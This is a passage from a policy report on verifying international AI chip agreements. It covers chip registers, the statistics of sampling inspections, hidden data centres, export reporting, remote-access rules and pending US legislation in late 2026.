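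*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that the difficulty of making advanced chips would protect a register against untraced "ghost chips". It also raises the question of privacy and suggests tracking only certain chips or large quantities. Shavit would similarly exempt individuals' purchases if they made up a small fraction of sales. An exemption would spare ordinary buyers from tracking, but a smuggler could qualify by splitting a large order into many small ones.

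The chips already sold are the hardest to register. Their owners would have to declare them when the agreement began, and inspectors would have to check whether the declarations were complete, as they did with Iraq's first declaration. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China in general. The other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. The two researchers think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, about 80 times the 12,200 in the hypothetical balance.

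### How many chips inspectors would have to check

Inspectors could not examine all 5 million chips, but two kinds of sampling would be enough, and Baker's scheme includes both. To find diverted chips, inspectors would pick serial numbers from the register and ask the owners to produce those chips. To find unregistered chips, they would pick chips in the server rooms and look them up in the register.

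The arithmetic is the same in each direction. If a share *f* of the chips is unregistered and inspectors check *n* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one is:

chance = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The number of checks needed for a chosen chance *p* is therefore:

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − f)

| Unregistered share | Chips out of 5 million | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
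| 1% | 50,000 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.244% | 12,200 | 943 | 1,886 |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 2,302 | 4,603 |
| 0.02% | 1,000 | 11,512 | 23,024 |

If the same share of chips is unregistered, inspectors need about as many checks in a stock of 20 million as in one of 5 million. But a fixed number of unregistered chips is a smaller share of a larger stock, so finding one takes more checks. Inspectors would need about 3,800 checks to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of 12,200 unregistered chips among 20.2 million. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so four people could do the work in a year, not counting travel or negotiations over access.

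Baker considered a much more demanding case, with 2.5 billion chips in the world and a violation that needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90 per cent chance of detection. By Baker's rough estimate, IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year in their inventories of nuclear sites, so this workload would be at most about four times what states already accept.

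The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every false chip they pick. If replicas deceived them half the time, they would need about 1,890 checks instead of 943. The formula also assumes that they pick chips at random from the whole stock. Inspectors would prefer to visit a few sites and check many chips at each, but this can be much less likely to detect cheating. If all the unregistered chips were at one of 500 data centres, a team that visited 50 at random would have a 10 per cent chance of visiting that one, however many chips it checked at each.

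Inspectors would also find honest mistakes. If careless bookkeeping made 0.5 per cent of the register's entries wrong, 943 checks would turn up about five innocent discrepancies and two or three caused by diversion. Inspectors would have to investigate each one, as UNSCOM did with individual engines, because they could not tell from the sample alone which were innocent.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a way to check chips without travelling to them. The US government would name chips by serial number, and their owners would have to send them to a nearby American embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. A chip that had been moved abroad would probably not get back in time. The government could lend replacement chips, and could begin in places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. The scheme depends on a register of owners, and staff would still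 have to spot a genuine serial number on the wrong chip.

Random checks would also be useful at chip factories. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests inspecting them at random to make sure that their production lines are not making unregistered chips.

### Chips outside the declared sites

Sampling declared data centres provides no information about undeclared ones. In the formula, *f* is the share of unregistered chips among those that inspectors can draw, which excludes any in a secret building. So *f* could be zero at every declared site while 12,200 chips ran elsewhere, and inspectors would not find them by checking more chips at the declared sites.

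A register based on factory records solves part of this problem. If the hidden chips are on the register, an inspector may pick one by its number, and its recorded owner will be unable to show it. If owners compile the register, they can leave the hidden chips out. Even a factory-based register would miss chips sold before it began and chips from factories outside the agreement.

To find those chips, inspectors would have to look for the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that open-source analysts can usually find a site with 10,000 H100s, mainly because it needs about 10 megawatts of power and unusually large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 fit in a shipping container. The 10,000 figure rests on one analysis of satellite images, in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts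 and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but a state that tried to conceal a site could hide a larger one.

A single site with the missing 12,200 chips would be just large enough to find, but a dozen sites with about 1,000 chips each would probably escape notice. Scher and Thiergart note that distributed training increasingly lets separate data centres work on one model, which is one reason they prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings.

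Nuclear inspectors learned this lesson in Iraq, where the IAEA had been checking declared sites while a secret programme operated in neighbouring buildings. Baker examined four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. In three, it had learned of them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. The fourth was Iraq, where the Security Council had given it special powers.

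### What a perfect count would not show

Governments would want to count AI chips mainly because of how people might use them, but a count cannot show how they are used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for hidden chips as one of several tasks. Inspectors would also have to confirm that known data centres had declared all their work, that the declared models came from the claimed training, and that those models met the agreed rules.

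Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware. Shavit therefore proposes that chips record their own activity by storing, at random moments, a digital fingerprint of the part of the model in their memory. An inspector later examining a chip could ask its owner for the training records behind a fingerprint, and both sides could rerun parts of the training on computers they trusted. Shavit acknowledges that nobody yet has a reliable way to detect forged training records, and that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features.

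This kind of inspection would also take far more work than counting. Shavit estimated that inspectors would need to make about 232,000 chip checks a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching any training run of about 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. The estimate assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The checks would occupy about 232 inspectors; the IAEA had 280 in 2021.

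Scher and Thiergart describe another approach, compute accounting, in which a data centre's owner shows that its verified work leaves too few chip-hours for a violation. The accounting would have to be very precise. If owners could explain 99 per cent of the computing time on 5 million chips, the other 1 per cent would equal 50,000 chips running all year, four times the number missing from the balance.

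Counting chips also cannot identify who uses them remotely. A chip with a genuine serial number could sit in the right rack in Malaysia and run a model for a customer in a country barred from buying it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors examine how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer. Of the eight international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only one restricts cloud access for countries outside the agreement, and only two require cloud companies to check who their customers are.

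Counting chips also would not show where a model goes after training. Shavit warns that people could copy a finished model without leaving a trace and run it on consumer graphics cards, which most of these proposals would not register.

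## An export-reporting system for AI hardware

Inspectors can look for an AI chip only if they know it exists, so an agreement on AI hardware would need a way to learn about new sales. The closest models are the export reports under the Additional Protocol and the UN's notices of exports to Iraq. No international system of this kind exists for AI hardware, but governments, companies and researchers have adopted or proposed parts of one.

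### Which goods to list

Officials applying Annex II have to judge what a part was designed for, but they could identify AI chips by measuring them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that current AI chips combine a large amount of high-bandwidth memory with specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI models. A list could set thresholds for speed and memory, so officials would not need to know what the buyer planned to do.

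| Goods | What reports would add | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, alone or in servers | Where each chip was supposed to go | Rented use, and resale within a country |
| High-bandwidth memory not yet attached to a chip | A rough limit on how many accelerators the buyer could make | Memory the buyer's country makes itself |
| Advanced chipmaking machines | Which factories could make advanced chips | How many chips each factory makes |

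Chipmaking machines may matter more than chips over the long run. The Additional Protocol leaves out dual-use machine tools, partly because so many ordinary firms buy them. That reason is weaker for the most advanced lithography machines, which only ASML makes. The draft agreement treats machines more strictly than chips because a machine can keep making new chips, while each chip is useful for a few years.

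Keeping the list up to date would be harder. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that chemical weapons inspectors still largely use procedures from 1997, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Annex II has not changed since the 1990s. If a list for AI hardware stayed fixed for that long, ordinary chips would exceed its limits and the reports would become useless. A technical committee could revise the limits on set dates, without waiting for each state to ratify the change.

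Any limit also leaves some chips out. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the China region in the three months to October 2026 (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Most of these chips were probably not for data centres, because Nvidia said in August that its sales to Chinese data centres were near zero (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). But the list's limit would have to be low enough to cover chips that a buyer could usefully connect in large numbers.

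### What a report would contain

The Additional Protocol requires four facts about each export. For accelerators, each would need some adjustment:

- **Identity.** The report would give the model and serial number of every chip, including chips inside servers. IAEA guidelines only suggest serial numbers, but inspectors would need them to follow a chip through several sales.
- **Quantity.** The number of chips means little without their performance, so the report would give both.
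- **Location.** The report would give the address of the data centre, because the buyer's billing address may be in another country.
- **Date.** The report would cover each later transfer as well as the first export.

The chips' location matters most. Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its revenue to Singapore, but only 1 per cent of the chips were used there, according to 2025 figures in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. If sellers reported the billing address, inspectors would spend much of their time on chips that had legally gone somewhere else.

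A report for AI chips should also name the buyer's ultimate parent company. US rules restrict many sales based on where that company has its headquarters, which may be in a different country from the chips.

Each state would report the chips that left its territory, so re-exports would produce a chain of reports that inspectors could connect by serial number. But a sale between two firms in the same country is not an export, so a chip could change owners several times without a report. To cover this gap, the draft agreement also requires notice of domestic transfers.

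### When the reports would arrive

Quarterly reports like those under the Additional Protocol would be too slow for accelerators. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers reached China within a few weeks in spring 2025. Under the Protocol's timetable, a government would have had until 29 August to report exports from April to June.

The draft agreement would instead require 14 days' notice before any transfer, and the agreement's technical body would have to approve it. Each member would also update its register of large chip clusters every 90 days. Advance notice would let inspectors watch a delivery or tag the chips on arrival, as they did in Iraq. But even the few notices for Iraq strained the joint unit, so a body that had to approve every sale of AI chips could quickly fall behind.

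As a compromise, sellers could give notice of large shipments and report small ones quarterly. To stop smugglers from splitting up orders, the threshold could apply to a buyer's total purchases in a quarter.

The importing state should confirm arrivals without being asked, as Iraq had to, so that inspectors would not have to reveal what they already knew. Customs officers should count the chips and provide the confirmation, because a dishonest distributor would repeat the seller's figures.

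### Visits and location checks

Inspectors would need a right to visit data centres, similar to complementary access under the Additional Protocol. The United States currently needs the consent of the governments concerned. Singapore cooperated with a US check at the cloud company Megaspeed in June 2025, and Wong offered in November 2026 to facilitate more. The check did not settle the matter, and in November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four government agencies had favoured putting Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*.

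Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely. Avellar and Grunewald describe how:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a challenge.
2. The chip answers using its secret key, which confirms its identity.
3. The server measures how long the answer took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a trusted server within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres from it. A slow answer proves much less, since the network may be slow or the owner may have added a delay. An attacker could also take over the server, or use faster connections to make a chip appear closer to its declared location than it is.

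Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. These checks would work only once someone had installed the chip and connected it to a network, so they would not detect a diversion from a warehouse. But a deadline for each chip's first response would help by flagging chips that never came online.

### Tips from companies

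A voluntary programme like the IAEA's could also collect tips about AI hardware, for example from a memory maker that received an unusual order or a server builder that turned down a customer. A foundry might recognise a design that matched a barred company's chip, as TSMC could have in the Huawei case. The United States already requires foundries to report quarterly on some of the chip designers they serve, so reporting by foundries does not have to be voluntary.

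Voluntary tips would still matter because companies notice things that no form covers, such as the consultant at SCOPE erasing his drawings. As in Iraq, companies would be more willing to report such details if inspectors kept the companies' names secret.

### An example with 1,000 accelerators

Suppose a chipmaker in Country A sells 1,000 H100s to a distributor in Country B on 10 January. The distributor says they are for a data centre in B. It installs 400 there and sends the other 600 to Country C, which A has barred from buying them. A and B belong to a reporting system modelled on the Additional Protocol, but C does not. The table covers this case and three variations on it.

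| What happens to the chips | Seller's report alone | Importer's report added | Site check added |
|---|---|---|---|
| All enter B, then 600 leave labelled "electrical parts" | Nothing | Nothing | 600 missing |
| All enter B, then 600 leave under their true name | Nothing | 600 went to C | 600 missing, as reported |
| 400 enter B, while 600 go straight from A to C | Nothing | 600 never arrived | 600 missing |
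| All stay in B, but a company in C rents 600 of them | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The seller's report would give 1,000 serial numbers and the data centre's address. Inspectors could only judge whether the order was plausible. If 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts, 1,000 need about one. A data centre with half a megawatt of power could not run them all, so its order would be suspicious for the same reason as Iraq's order for growth media.

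The importer's report would expose chips that never reached B and any re-exports that the distributor described honestly. It would not help if the distributor lied on the export form, because B would truthfully confirm that 1,000 chips had arrived and would have no record that any had left.

A site check would quickly show that chips are missing, because 60 per cent of them are gone. If inspectors asked to see five chips, chosen at random by serial number, they would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.4⁵). If the distributor had installed replicas that fooled the inspectors half the time, the chance would fall to 83 per cent, and ten checks would raise it to 97 per cent.

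The result could still come too late. On the Protocol's timetable, B might not confirm the shipment until late July. If the 600 chips left on 5 February, they could have been running in C for almost six months before inspectors visited the data centre. The visit would also not reveal where the chips had gone. Inspectors would have 600 serial numbers, but these would help only if the chips later appeared in a country that admitted inspectors.

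### When no chip crosses a border

In the last row of the table, the reports are correct and every chip is in place, but a company in a barred country is using the chips. Export reports cannot reveal this because nothing has been exported.

US rules had the same problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS changed its approach with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that remotely supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in certain countries, including China. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

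The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or roughly 15,800 units, so the limit equals about 760 H100s.

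In the invented example, the 600 rented chips would provide about 9.5 million units, so a Chinese customer could rent them without triggering the licence requirement. If the customer rented another 600 at a second data centre that shared the work, the total would exceed the limit, because the rule counts linked data centres together. The rule also covers access through intermediaries and data centres that start serving such a customer after receiving their chips.

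An international system would need similar information from data centres, namely how much computing they supply to each large customer and who ultimately owns that customer. This would resemble Annex I of the Additional Protocol, under which states declare certain domestic activities, more than an export report. It would also be harder to verify, because a front company can rent computing as easily as it can buy chips. BIS expects exporters to keep records of a data centre's customer checks and to treat a refusal to provide them as a warning sign.

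### Three published proposals

The draft agreement, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes well beyond reporting. It would prohibit members from selling AI chips without the technical body's authorisation. Its article on production would work as follows:

- Monitoring would start in the factories that make logic chips and high-bandwidth memory, and continue through testing, packaging, assembly, sale and installation.
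- Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.
- The technical body would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to outsiders.
- Sales of chipmaking machines, even between members, would need consensus in an executive council that initially consisted of the United States and China.
- The council could limit how many AI chips members made each year.

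The institute's researchers acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. They defend the factory checks by citing the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which inspectors monitored the exits of former missile plants. That precedent supports counting what leaves a factory, but it is weaker support for giving two governments a veto over machine sales, because the missile treaty did not regulate a commercial industry.

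Avellar and Grunewald propose checks that the United States could introduce within about a year under its existing export rules. Chipmakers, exporters or accredited auditors would do much of the work, because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The government has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027. Auditors would follow a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records.

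Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of these document checks as low, because companies can forge papers and nobody could trace every sale through the many small resellers. They see the checks mainly as a way to confirm that US companies are not selling directly to barred customers. They rate site visits, random returns of chips and location checks as highly effective.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international inspectorate. They studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time, while treaties with more members used inspectors from an institution 47 per cent of the time. These figures describe what governments agreed to, not which inspectors were better at catching violations.

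The proposed inspectorate would deal with industry as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does, and would model its monitoring network on that of the organisation that watches for nuclear tests. It would draw continuously on four sources: semiconductor export data, power grid data, cloud service data and voluntary reports. Anomalies would trigger visits automatically, because states have often been unwilling to accuse a country with a powerful ally.

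The proposals would handle the hypothetical distributor differently. Under the draft agreement, the distributor would have to request approval to send 600 chips to C, and the technical body would normally refuse. A dishonest distributor would not ask, so inspectors would have to use the register to discover that the chips were missing. Under Avellar and Grunewald's scheme, the distributor could be caught when it failed to return one of the 600 chips. An automatic trigger would work only if the data looked unusual. The missing chips would reduce the data centre's power use by about 0.6 megawatts, which might show on the site's own meter but probably not in data for a whole grid.

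### Objections to reporting

**Commercial secrecy.** Reports would show who bought which chips and how many, and competitors would like to have that information. But the four basic facts do not include prices, and the IAEA has long kept states' declarations confidential. US export filings already contain much of this information, and the government does not publish them.

Leaks are a more serious problem when rival governments belong to the same body, since a list of large data centres could also help a military planner. The draft agreement would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, but its drafters admit that members may see different rules for different sites as unfair. Staff turnover would add to the risk, because inspectors who understood the industry could leave to work for the companies they had inspected. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that international inspectors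 earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

**Burden.** In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, opposed a bill on tracking chips and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a US congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Foster had an interest in saying so and had nothing in writing, but an announcement Nvidia made on 30 November supports his claim. The company said that cloud companies outside the United States specialising in AI computing would have to use its location-tracking software.

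Sellers could probably produce the reports cheaply, because they already record serial numbers and file export forms. Investigating discrepancies would be a greater burden. If companies exported 5 million chips a year and 0.5 per cent of the entries contained an honest mistake, investigators would face 25,000 false alarms. They could reduce this work by rejecting incomplete forms automatically and investigating the largest discrepancies first.

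Most advanced chips, memory and chipmaking machines come from companies in the United States and places friendly to it, so China could reasonably suspect those governments of exaggerating its purchases in export reports or leaving out American ones. China already distrusts American export policy, and its foreign ministry called the November rule economic coercion.

A neutral secretariat would help, because its findings would be harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Inspectors could also test a report without trusting its source, by asking to see the chips with the serial numbers it lists. If China said it had never received them, however, inspectors could not settle the dispute from paperwork alone, because a false report and a hidden purchase would look the same.

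China would also gain from such a system, because the same factories' records would include chips supplied to American companies. It could compare the reports with its own intelligence. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that an AI treaty should forbid members from obstructing one another's satellites and other monitoring, a protection they found only in treaties between two states.

Governments in third countries may have a different reason to hide diversions. Under the November rule, the United States will consider import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. The threat encourages them to stop smuggling, but it also discourages them from reporting smuggling that has already happened. An international system would work better if a government that promptly reported a diversion did not risk the same penalties as one that concealed it.

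### What exists in December 2026

The United States collects the most information. Exporters file the details of each shipment in a government system before the goods leave. The November rule requires licences for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, but exempts buyers with US-headquartered parent companies if the exporter submits certain reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

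The rule also ended a programme for approved data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Members had to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. These logs and reports were among the few official records of what a buyer still had, rather than what it had received. BIS could require the same information as a condition of new licences.

Congress was close to passing three more bills in early December. Eastland reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. None of the three had become law by 4 December.

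| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad |
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limits remote access |
| Match Act | Pushes allies to restrict chipmaking machines for China |

The Match Act could also produce useful records. Its drafters dropped a proposed ban on servicing restricted machines already in China, and companies would instead need US permission. Their applications would presumably show where the machines were and whether they still worked.

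The Chip Security Act is the closest of the three to a reporting system. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gave the Commerce Department a year to require tracking measures. These could include location checks or periodic audits. Companies would have to report when a measure failed to rule out that a chip had been diverted. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits could be predictable, so owners could move evidence before the auditors arrived. This is a fair criticism, although the department could choose to make the audits random.

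The same version allowed the department to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, but did not require it. Rehman argues that the bill should require this record, because inspectors could use it to verify a future treaty. The final bill may differ. A separate proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department explicit authority over rented computing, which might protect the November rule from a legal challenge.

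No international body appears to receive reports on exports of AI chips. Governments publish customs statistics, but these omit serial numbers and do not reliably separate accelerators from other equipment.

The US–China talks on AI have not filled this gap. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Neither the September announcements nor Bessent's remarks mention chip records.

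Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the US-China talks to cover technological cooperation or comprehensive AI governance. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the limited results in September might be close to the most the relationship allowed. Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst, said that even an incident channel would first need domestic rules requiring companies in both countries to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for when one government should notify the other. A system for reporting chip sales would need the same two steps, as well as an agreement between the two governments on who could check the reports.
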